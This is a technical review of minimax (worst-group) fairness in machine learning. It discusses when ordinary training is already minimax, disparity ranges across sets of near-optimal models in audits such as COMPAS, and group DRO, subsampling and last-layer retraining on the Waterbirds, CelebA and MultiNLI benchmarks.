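The minimax model in this class puts about 88% of the weight on group B, which gives a ≈ 0.45 and b ≈ 0.985:

risk of A = 0.9 × 0.45² + 0.1 × 0.985² ≈ 0.28

risk of B = 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.015² + 0.25 ≈ 0.28

In the richest class, models take group membership as an input. Both kinds of training then produce a model that predicts 0 for group A and 1 for group B, with risks of 0 and 0.25 respectively.

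| Model class | Training | Risk of A | Risk of B (worst-group risk) | Average risk | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | Ordinary | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Constants | Minimax | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 90%-accurate group signal | Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 90%-accurate group signal | Minimax | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Group visible | Either | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

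Minimax training cuts the worst-group risk by more than half when the models are constants, by about a third when they use the noisy signal, and not at all when they use group membership. The extra information lowers group B's risk more than any reweighting does, and it also lowers group A's risk.

The gap between groups is a poor guide here to which model is best. It is 0.85 for the ordinary constant, 0 for the minimax constant and 0.25 in the richest class, yet the richest class is the best of the three for both groups.

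### When ordinary training is already minimax

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, proved that the last row of the table is an example of a general rule. Ordinary training gives a minimax model on the training data if the groups don't overlap and the model class meets two conditions:

- **C1, recoverable groups.** For each group, the class contains a function of the features that equals 1 for the group's members and 0 for everyone else.
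- **C2, joinable models.** If f, g and h are in the class, so is the model h(x)f(x) + (1 − h(x))g(x). When h is the indicator of a group, this joined model uses f for the group's members and g for everyone else.

Decision trees of unlimited depth can meet C2, because two trees can be joined by splitting on group membership at the root and placing one tree under each branch. Trees with a depth limit fail the condition, since the joined tree can exceed the limit by one level.

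Linear models also fail C2, even when group membership is among the features. Suppose a feature x is equally often −1 and 1, the outcome equals x in group A, and it equals −x in group B. A linear model can shift its predictions up or down for a group, but it must use the same slope for both groups. With group shares of 80% and 20%, ordinary training chooses a slope of 0.6, which gives risks of 0.16 and 2.56. The minimax slope is 0, which gives both groups a risk of 1. A model with a separate slope for each group would make no errors.

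The proof that C1 and C2 are sufficient is by contradiction. Let f be the model from ordinary training, and suppose some group has a lower risk under its group-best model than under f. By C1 and C2, the class contains a joined model that uses the group-best model for that group and f for everyone else. This model has a lower loss on that group and the same loss on everyone else, so its average loss is lower than f's. But f has the lowest average loss in the class, so no such group exists.

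Every group therefore gets the lowest risk that any model in the class could give it, so the model is minimax, lies on the Pareto front and satisfies the lexicographic rule. Randomising over models can't lower any group's risk further, because a group's expected risk under a mixture is an average of its risks under the individual models, and none of those is lower.

The theorem assumes exact training, and its guarantee weakens most for small groups when training is inexact. If the average loss ends up ε above the minimum, the same argument shows only that a group with share s of the data is within ε/s of its group-best risk. With ε = 0.001, a group that makes up half the data is within 0.002 of its best, but a group that makes up 1% may be 0.1 away. If minimax training ends up within ε of its optimum, the worst-group error is within ε of the lowest achievable, whatever the group's size. Minimax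 training may therefore still be worthwhile for a tiny group, even when the model class is very rich.

C1 as stated also rules out overlapping groups. Singh and colleagues suggest replacing them with their intersections, such as Asian men and Black women. If every intersection has its lowest possible risk, so does every larger group made up of them, since its risk is a weighted average of theirs.

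### When the features only hint at the group

One relaxed version of the theorem covers features that identify only part of a group. Suppose the model class contains a test that picks out at least a fraction k of a group's members and no one outside it. If the class can also join models, ordinary training does as well on those members as the group-best model. The theorem gives no guarantee for the rest of the group.

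The noisy signal in the example doesn't qualify, because eight of the 26 people with a B flag belong to group A. Suppose instead that the flag picks out 90% of group B and nobody from group A. A model trained in the ordinary way then predicts 1 for the flagged people, whose risk is 0.25, the lowest possible. It predicts 2/82, or about 0.02, for everybody else, so the unflagged tenth of group B has a risk of about 1.20. Group B's overall risk is 0.35, compared with 0.27 under the minimax model in the same class.

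The other relaxed version covers label-consistent groups, where the best prediction for a record doesn't depend on which group the person belongs to. If ordinary training finds the best possible prediction for every record, no other model can lower any group's risk, because that risk is an average over the group's records. The closed-form solution of Martinez and colleagues already implied this for unlimited data and unrestricted models.

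The assumption about training is strong when the sample is finite. If every record is unique, as is common with detailed numerical features, the best prediction for each training record is its recorded outcome, so the model has to fit the training data perfectly.

Neither version helps when the outcome itself defines the groups, as in the MIMIC-III experiment, because no feature reveals the outcome in advance.

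### Thirty-six data sets and five kinds of model

Singh and colleagues assembled 36 classification tasks, each with two to 12 groups, to compare ordinary training with minimax training. The smallest data set has records of 299 heart patients and the largest has records of 378,817 Californians. They trained five kinds of model: logistic regression, linear support vector classifiers, decision trees of depth 8, random forests (averages of many trees) and neural networks with two hidden layers. For minimax training they used MinimaxFair, with up to 10,000 rounds, or 200 for the networks. They held out 30% of each data set for testing. The features included group membership, so C1 held by design and only C2 was in doubt.

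An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that two methods perform equally, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Singh and colleagues instead used tests that start by assuming a difference. Their equivalence test assumes that the average worst-group results differ by at least 0.01 in either direction, and their non-inferiority test assumes that ordinary training is worse by at least 0.01. For accuracy, this threshold is one percentage point. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence against the starting assumption, and so in favour of ordinary training.

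The table gives the p-values for non-inferiority to minimax training.

| Model | Log-loss, training data | Accuracy, training data | Log-loss, held-out data | Accuracy, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7324 | 0.0706 | 0.7877 | 0.0004 |
| Linear support vector classifier | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Decision tree, depth 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0281 | 0.0605 | < 0.0001 |
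| Random forest | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | 0.0025 | < 0.0001 |
| Neural network | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Ordinary training passed on held-out accuracy for all five kinds of model, including the linear models that fail C2. This is the study's most useful result for someone choosing a training method.

Logistic regression clearly failed the test on log-loss. Its p-value was above 0.5, which in a one-sided test means the observed average was on the wrong side of the threshold. On average, then, the worst-off group's log-loss was more than 0.01 higher under ordinary training than under minimax training. The theory allows for this, since logistic regression can't join models.

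The equivalence tests against MinimaxFair mostly failed, often because ordinary training did better than minimax training. For random forests on training log-loss, the equivalence p-value was 0.98 although the non-inferiority p-value was 0.001. The equivalence p-value is the larger of the p-values from two one-sided tests, one in each direction, so the 0.98 must mean that ordinary training did better by more than 0.01. The support vector classifiers, neural networks and depth-8 trees show the same pattern on this measure. An exact minimax model can't do worse than any other model in its class on the measure it minimises, so MinimaxFair had probably failed to find one.

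Singh and colleagues also compared ordinary training with a separate model for each group, a comparison that doesn't depend on MinimaxFair. On the training data, random forests passed both tests on both measures. This may mean little, because random forests at their default settings can memorise the training data, and all these methods tie when every group has zero training error. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a fairness toolkit, reports a forest that correctly classified 100% of the training records in the Adult income data but only 86% of the test records.

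Depth-8 trees had a non-inferiority p-value of 0.998 when compared with separate trees on training log-loss. A one-sided p-value this close to 1 is strong evidence that the separate trees were better by more than 0.01, as expected if a depth limit prevents joining. On held-out data, however, the single shared tree was better by more than 0.01. The separate trees probably overfitted, since each learned from fewer people. Singh and colleagues were puzzled to find that the theorem's predictions held up better on new data than on the training data, and overfitting may explain that too.

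### What the failed tests show

Singh and colleagues varied tree depth to see whether the coincidence disappears in less expressive model classes. For accuracy, the equivalence p-value was 0.028 at depth 8, 0.0075 at depth 4 and 0.14 at depth 2. They conclude that the theorem is unlikely to hold as models become less expressive.

The theory gives good reason to expect this, but the three p-values are weak support. The p-value is lowest at depth 4, so there is no steady trend. A p-value of 0.14 means the data couldn't rule out a shortfall of one percentage point, which isn't evidence of one. A few erratic data sets could produce the same p-value. Because 0.14 is below 0.5, the average shortfall in the sample was under one point even at depth 2. Average differences in worst-group accuracy, with their uncertainty, would have been more direct evidence.

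Many of the 36 tasks are also similar, because 24 come from a single US census survey. These cover three prediction problems in each of four states, with groups defined once by sex and once by race. The significance tests treat all 36 tasks as independent, so the p-values are probably too small.

Neural networks gave the most puzzling result. They narrowly failed the comparison with separate networks on training log-loss (p = 0.069), although they should be flexible enough to pass every comparison. Some networks trained with MinimaxFair also had much lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that repeated retraining leads networks to different minima, and they note that MinimaxFair has no convergence guarantee when the loss isn't convex.

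The limit of 200 rounds may have contributed. Even with a perfect weighted-training oracle, the bound for MinimaxFair with four groups allows an excess worst-group loss of about 0.06 after 200 rounds, six times the threshold in the tests. After 10,000 rounds, the bound falls to about 0.008. The experiment is therefore a better test of MinimaxFair with a limited number of rounds than of what a minimax neural network could achieve. Gradient-boosted trees, which add trees to correct earlier errors, were left out because the minimax program stopped after fewer than ten rounds.

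Singh and colleagues also tested models without group membership as a feature, using 33 of the data sets, or 23 for the networks. This is closer to the position of a lender that isn't allowed to use a protected attribute. On held-out accuracy, ordinary training passed the non-inferiority test against both minimax training and separate models for all four kinds of model tested. For random forests, it also passed the equivalence test against minimax training, with a p-value of 0.006. The remaining features may have revealed enough about group membership, or membership may have added little to their ability to predict the outcome, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

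### Tree ensembles against robust neural networks

A larger comparison from the previous year had similar results. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) tried more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model on eight tabular data sets, each with four groups formed from two attributes such as race and sex. The models included four kinds of tree ensemble with ordinary training, three methods for equalising outcomes across groups, and seven robust methods. One of the robust methods was group DRO, a form of distributionally robust optimisation that trains against the worst mixture of named groups and so has the minimax objective.

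The tree ensembles matched or beat the other methods on worst-group accuracy on almost every data set. On three of the four largest, XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, was significantly better than group DRO on both overall and worst-group accuracy. Other methods had the highest worst-group accuracy in only two cases, with a robust method ahead on Adult and an equalising method ahead on Communities and Crime. Neither lead was statistically significant, and both methods were at settings that gave less than their best overall accuracy.

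The trees were also faster to train and less sensitive to their settings. On a census data set of 499,350 people, 12,000 XGBoost runs took one day on a CPU, or about seven seconds each, while 3,250 runs of a robust method took 58 days of GPU time, or about 26 minutes each. The number of runs affects the comparison because Gardner and colleagues compare the best results each method reached, and a method with more runs has more chances of a lucky result.

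Choosing among trained models was also easier for trees. Across data sets and methods, the median correlation between overall and worst-group accuracy was 0.87, so picking the most accurate model usually gave good worst-group accuracy. Researchers who study robust methods often select models by their average loss on the worst-predicted fraction of cases, regardless of group. Selecting models this way substantially lowered worst-group accuracy for group DRO and another robust method but hardly changed it for XGBoost.

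The trees' advantage in this study could come from the model class alone, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so the study doesn't show that the minimax objective is useless. All the robust methods used neural networks, because their training needs a loss that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and trees don't provide one. Neural networks were generally weaker than tree ensembles on tabular data at the time. Singh and colleagues partly addressed this by training the same kind of model with and without MinimaxFair. MinimaxFair didn't measurably improve their forests' held-out accuracy, which suggests that the model class explains most of the trees' advantage.

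### Groups that no feature can reveal

Delaney and colleagues show what happens when a rich model class can't recover the groups. They trained XGBoost on Adult, with four groups formed by crossing sex with the outcome, whether the person earned a high income. Their toolkit, OxonFair, leaves the trained model alone and instead searches for a separate decision threshold for each sex. It chooses the thresholds on validation data. On test data the results were:

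| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% | 86.6% |
| Minimax training, a variant of the algorithm by Abernethy and colleagues | 77.9% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary training with OxonFair thresholds | 80.5% | 84.6% |

Ordinary training is far from minimax here, although XGBoost is one of the most flexible methods for tabular data. Even a flexible model can't satisfy C1 when group membership depends on the outcome the model must predict.

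The thresholds raised worst-group accuracy by 20.9 points and lowered overall accuracy by two points, outperforming minimax training on both measures. This supports the earlier suggestion that a hospital could simply lower its alarm threshold. However, the comparison covers only one data set, and the thresholds require knowing or estimating each person's sex when the model makes a decision.

Validation data probably helped. Minimax XGBoost's worst-group accuracy was 85.2% in training but more than seven points lower on new people. The same paper gives starker examples of unfairness that appears only on test data. The random forest that memorised Adult found the same share of true positives in every group in training, but on test data the gap between groups was 7.5 points. For XGBoost on records of heart-attack patients, this gap rose from zero to 11.8 points.

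### How much equally accurate models can differ

Even within one model class, the average error is a poor guide to a model's error on particular groups. If a group makes up 5% of the data, its error can rise by 20 percentage points while the average rises by only one. Two models can also have the same average error but err on different people. If each is wrong about 25% of cases and their mistakes don't overlap, the models disagree about half the population.

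The set of good models, or Rashomon set, consists of the models whose loss is close to the best, or to that of some benchmark. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) presents a method for finding the smallest and largest disparity in this set. The method reverses the usual fairness problem by fixing how much accuracy a developer can give up, then optimising the disparity.

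They applied it to COMPAS, the proprietary risk score that the Broward County data is named after. Their alternatives were logistic regressions that used only age and number of prior offences and whose training loss was within 1% of the score's. The table gives Black defendants' average predicted risk minus white defendants'.

| Defendants compared | Smallest disparity among good models | Largest disparity among good models | COMPAS |
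|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not reoffend | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had larger disparities than any good model in the class, which means plenty of less discriminatory alternatives existed. This matters for the "business necessity" defence in US discrimination law, which lets an organisation justify a practice that disadvantages a protected group if no less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

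The positive minimums in the last two rows come from a search of only logistic regressions on two features. The search doesn't show whether a richer model class, or more information about the defendants, would allow a disparity of zero. Coston and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to eliminate these disparities without making predictions worse, which is a stronger conclusion than the results support.

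*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) tested this dependence by comparing two model classes on the same data. A scoring system adds up whole-number points for a person's features and compares the total with a threshold. A decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can merge again. In this study, each node of a diagram could test a weighted combination of features, so a single node could do everything a scoring system can. For both classes, the program proved that it had found the smallest and largest disparities.

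The task was to predict which credit-card customers in Taiwan would default. The table gives the range of the difference in predicted default rates (men minus women), averaged over five random training samples of 500 people. A tolerance of 10% allows models whose error exceeds the lowest in the class by up to a tenth of the gap between that lowest error and the error of predicting the more common outcome for everyone.

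| Model class | 1% tolerance | 10% tolerance | 20% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring systems, up to 15 coefficients | −0.160 to 0.059 | −0.215 to 0.120 | −0.236 to 0.137 |
| Scoring systems, up to 9 coefficients | No such model | −0.124 to −0.009 | −0.176 to 0.053 |
| Decision diagrams, up to 7 nodes | −0.279 to 0.193 | −0.310 to 0.229 | −0.330 to 0.244 |
| Decision diagrams, up to 4 nodes | −0.272 to 0.181 | −0.292 to 0.202 | −0.312 to 0.215 |

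At the 1% tolerance, the range for the larger decision diagrams is more than twice as wide as for the larger scoring systems. For scoring systems with at most nine coefficients, the whole range is negative at the 10% tolerance, so all of these models predict a higher default rate for women. A lender that had to use a short, readable scoring system could present this disparity as a business necessity. The decision diagrams undermine that defence because their ranges include models that favour women and models that favour men, but the diagrams are much harder to read.

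Langlade and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the disparity against women in the short scoring systems as certifiably inevitable. The upper limit of −0.009 is an average over five samples, with a standard deviation of 0.108. If all five limits were zero or below, they couldn't vary that much around that average, so the limit was above zero in at least one sample. Each certificate also applies only to one sample of 500 people, and the result may differ for another sample of customers.

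The contrast between model classes is even sharper on COMPAS. At a 20% tolerance, every scoring system with five coefficients predicted reoffending for African-Americans at a rate at least 18.7 percentage points higher than for everyone else. With four-node decision diagrams, the rate for African-Americans could be as much as 34 points lower than for everyone else.

### What an audit measures

These ranges describe differences between groups' predictions, not worst-group error, but both measures depend on the data and the model class together. An auditor who finds a large disparity in one model therefore can't conclude that the population makes it unavoidable. A model with no disparity may still serve every group poorly.

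The result can also depend on which people are audited. Coston and colleagues studied 7,414 applications for personal loans at an Australian bank, which funded only 44.9% of them. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so they simulated outcomes for everyone to have a known answer for comparison. Measuring only the funded applicants understated the disparity between disadvantaged regions and the rest. A richer model class wouldn't fix this, because the audit would still leave out the rejected applicants.

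An auditor can separate the effect of the model class from other sources of risk by reporting each group's risk, then repeating the measurement on the same people with a richer class. In the three-class example, group B's risk under ordinary training falls from 0.89 to 0.43 and then to 0.25. The total reduction of 0.64 is the risk that came from models that couldn't tell the groups apart, which a developer could have avoided if the law allowed the necessary features. Reducing the remaining 0.25 would require information that distinguishes the members of group B from one another.

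## Waterbirds and celebrity photographs: group DRO in neural networks

A large neural network can often fit its training data perfectly. Every group's training error is then zero, so ordinary training produces a minimax model on that data, which is broadly consistent with the theorem on rich model classes. The same network may still be wrong about most new members of a small group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured this gap between training error and error on new data, and found ways to narrow it. Their minimax objective came from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which aims for models that still work when the population changes.

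### From possible populations to the worst group

DRO starts from a set of possible populations and minimises the expected loss on the worst of them. In group DRO, the possible populations are all the mixtures of K named groups. If group k makes up a share qₖ of the population, the model's expected loss is

q₁ × R₁(h) + … + q_K × R_K(h)

where the shares are non-negative and add up to 1. For a fixed model this is linear in the shares. It is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when the population consists entirely of that group. With group risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, an equal mixture has an expected loss of about 0.27, while a population drawn only from the third group has a loss of 0.5. The worst mixture can therefore always be a single group, and group DRO has the minimax objective.

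Minimizing worst-group error is useful even apart from fairness, because it limits the error when the proportions of the groups change. If the distribution within each group stays the same, a model with a worst-group error of 0.15 has an error of at most 0.15 on any future mix of those groups. Training against a broader set of distributions, such as all those within some distance of the training data, would not require naming the groups. Sagawa and colleagues avoid such sets because they can include implausible populations that make the model too cautious.

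### Birds pasted onto backgrounds

Each of their three data sets has a spurious attribute, a feature that usually accompanies the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. They formed one group for every combination of label and attribute.

| Data set | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
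| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words such as "never" in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs where the second sentence follows and contains a negation |

CelebA contains celebrity photographs. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto landscapes. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are over water and 95% of the landbirds over land.

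As in the intensive-care experiment, the groups depend on the outcome, and the model is not given them at prediction time. These tasks also have little at stake for anyone. They test whether training can stop a network from relying on a shortcut, and they provide only indirect evidence about fairness.

### Perfect training scores, poor test scores

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned two standard pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for the images and BERT for the sentences. They first used the usual settings, then two kinds of regularisation, which restricts a network to keep it from fitting its training data too closely. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

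| Data set | Regularisation | Ordinary training: training data | Ordinary training: test data | Group DRO: training data | Group DRO: test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
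| CelebA | Strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Both methods fitted nearly every training example and had high average accuracy on new data, around 95% on CelebA. But they generalised poorly to new examples from the worst group.

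Waterbirds is an exception. Group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy by 16.9 points even though both networks had perfect training scores. Sagawa and colleagues write that they found no improvement in this setting, which is wrong for this data set. The error bars in one of their later comparisons imply that the worst group had about 640 test images, so luck in the test sample can't explain a gap that large. A more likely explanation is that many networks fit the training data perfectly and score equally well on the objective, but the group weights influence which one training produces.

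### Why regularisation matters

A rule that uses only the background correctly classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, or 95%, but misclassifies all 240 in which the bird and the background don't match. Suppose a model class contains this rule and another that uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group. Ordinary training selects the background rule because its average accuracy is higher. Group DRO selects the bird rule because its worst-group accuracy is 90%, while the background rule's is zero.

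A model could also follow the background but memorise the 240 exceptions. It would make no training errors in any group, so it would be optimal under both objectives, but on new images it would do as badly as the background rule. The minimax objective loses its effect here because a model that can memorise can fit every group in the training data without trading errors in one for errors in another.

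Regularisation prevents the network from memorising the training images. The strong penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from 0.0001, the usual value for ResNet-50, to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. Early stopping limited training to one pass through the images, instead of 50 for CelebA and 300 for Waterbirds. The network has as many parameters as before, but training can effectively reach far fewer models. None of these models fits all the training images, so the choice of objective matters again.

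Regularising ordinary training lowered its worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3% with the penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping, although average accuracy stayed above 93%. After one pass through the data, the network had learned something close to the background rule. The most striking comparisons between group DRO and ordinary training, 86.0% against 6.7% on Waterbirds and 88.3% against 25.0% on CelebA, therefore exaggerate what group DRO adds, since nobody who cared about the worst group would stop ordinary training that early. When Sagawa and colleagues chose the best settings for each method separately, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.4% against 63.7% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, 88.9% against 47.8% on CelebA and 77.7% against 66.4% on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower.

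Group DRO can help even when the groups are not exactly right. In another CelebA experiment, the algorithm used "wearing lipstick" in place of sex, along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% under ordinary training with the same penalty.

### A correction for small groups

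Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise worse than large ones. On Waterbirds under group DRO, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of this gap to each group's training loss:

choose h to minimise the maximum over k of Rₖ(h) + C/√nₖ

Here nₖ is the size of group k, and C is a constant that the developer tunes on validation data. The best value on Waterbirds was C = 2, which adds 0.27 to the training loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The method therefore treats the two groups as doing equally well when the small group's training loss is about 0.23 lower than the large group's. With C = 4 the correction was too large, and the larger groups did worse.

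The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, it lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. It would have no effect on ordinary training, because there the extra terms add up to the same constant for every model.

### Training on one example at a time

The algorithm for group DRO is another game between a learner and a regulator, but both sides now take small steps. It keeps a weight qₖ for each group, and the weights add up to 1. Each step goes as follows:

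1. Choose a group k at random, with equal probability for every group, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the network's loss on that example and multiply qₖ by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Move the network's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on the example, with the length of the step proportional to qₖ.

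The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes over the data, because each step is a single small update, unlike a round of MinimaxFair. An earlier version of group DRO put all its weight on whichever group had the highest average loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that version unstable in some settings and could not guarantee that it would converge. Abernethy and colleagues later proved that a similar rule converges when the loss is convex.

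The guarantee for the gradual version also requires a convex loss. After T steps, the average of all the parameter settings so far has an expected worst-group loss within

2K × √(10 × (W²L² + M² ln K) / T)

of the minimum, where W limits the size of the parameters, L the steepness of the loss and M the loss itself. With four groups and all three limits equal to 1, getting within 0.01 takes about 15 million steps. That is affordable, because each step reads a single example. But the theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and in the experiments Sagawa and colleagues used the network from the best pass through the data instead of an average.

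### Reweighting and throwing data away

A simpler approach is to sample every group equally often and otherwise train as usual. In theory, group DRO should sometimes do better, because equal weights may not be the ones that make the minimax model optimal. If the Pareto front has a dent, there may be no such weights. In an example from Sagawa and colleagues, the minimax model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

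In their experiments, group DRO beat equal sampling by a modest margin on the images and by a large one on MultiNLI. The 5.6-point lead on CelebA amounts to correctly classifying about ten more of the roughly 180 blond men in the test set. Group DRO also had more chances to find a good setting on the image data, because the search covered several values of C in addition to the settings tried for the other methods.

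Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method. They added an even cruder method, subsampling, which randomly discards data until every group is the size of the smallest. The table compares their worst-group test accuracies with the earlier ones.

| Data set | Year of study | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Subsampling | Group DRO |
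|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2019 | 63.7% | 88.0% | – | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds | 2021 | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 2019 | 47.8% | 83.3% | – | 88.9% |
| CelebA | 2021 | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| MultiNLI | 2019 | 66.4% | 64.8% | – | 77.7% |
| MultiNLI | 2021 | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |

Ordinary training improved the most between the studies, gaining 22 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA. Both studies selected models by their worst-group accuracy on validation data, but the 2019 study tested only three penalty strengths for the image networks, while the later one also varied the learning rate and batch size. Much of group DRO's apparent advantage in 2019 may therefore have come from a weak baseline.

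Subsampling did about as well as group DRO on the two image data sets while using only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 3.4% of CelebA. The fourth data set, CivilComments, consists of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. Over all four data sets, group DRO averaged 80.5% and subsampling 78.8%, but without MultiNLI, subsampling would be ahead by almost a point. A typical pass through the data took five minutes with subsampling and 39 with group DRO.

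MultiNLI may be different because its shortcut is weak. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so the network has to learn other features anyway, and discarding 96% of the data hurts more than removing the shortcut helps. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that group DRO does better because it can adjust the weights by as much as the problem requires.

Subsampling also depends much less on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only weakly regularised models, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for equal sampling. This is consistent with the earlier explanation that weighting examples can have no effect on a network that fits them all perfectly. Subsampling instead changes the data so that the shortcut no longer works, and the network can't learn it.

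### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that networks that fail on Waterbirds have still learned what a waterbird looks like. An ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the usual test images, but 93.7% when the birds were shown against a plain grey background. Even a network that had never seen a mismatched bird and background in training went from 38.4% to 94%.

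The problem was in the network's last layer, a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute, which gave too much weight to the background. In deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues keep the earlier layers fixed and train a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. This amounts to logistic regression, takes minutes, and has one setting to tune.

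Its worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO. The method doesn't need group labels for the main training set, but it trains the last layer on group-labelled validation data, which group DRO used only to choose settings. That is a considerable advantage on Waterbirds, because the validation set contains more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. It contains 133, according to *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026).

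Retraining the last layer sometimes helped even when the held-out data seemed no better balanced than the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the training and held-out data, and found that retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced. Earlier methods that seemed to work without group labels had been balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong. The researchers had first suspected a geometric effect, in which the training examples of each class collapse to nearly identical features, but they didn't find this collapse within the usual length of training.

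So last-layer retraining is mostly a low-compute way to balance data. It also relies on the earlier layers having learned the right features, which is less certain outside these benchmarks. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

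### Group labels for choosing a model

Every result in the table of the two studies relies on validation data with group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues instead selected models by average validation accuracy, as a developer without those labels would have to, group DRO's average worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points, to 65.6%. Ordinary training with group-labelled validation data reached 73.5%. In these experiments, group labels were more useful for choosing a model than for training one.

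The effect can be even larger for methods advertised as needing no group labels. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified. For CelebA, *SAGE* (2026) lists the method's worst-group accuracy as 81.1% with group-labelled validation data and 40.6% without, and its average accuracy as 88.0% in both cases. *ProME* (2026) still follows the common practice of training without group labels but using them to select the model.

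Waterbirds makes this selection unusually easy. Sagawa and colleagues divided each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, and they warned that a developer would normally have a validation set as skewed as the training data. A skewed validation set of the same size would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133. If a model's true accuracy on that group is 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 2.6 points with 133 images and 8 points with 14. Eight points is more than the gap between most of the methods in the table, so a developer choosing among 50 settings would often pick one that scored well by chance.

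*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested several methods, including group DRO and deep feature reweighting, on small data sets where the validation data had the same spurious correlation as the training data. They found that model selection was unreliable because there were so few minority examples. The most consistent method in their study was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates altered images that expose the shortcut and adds them to the training data.

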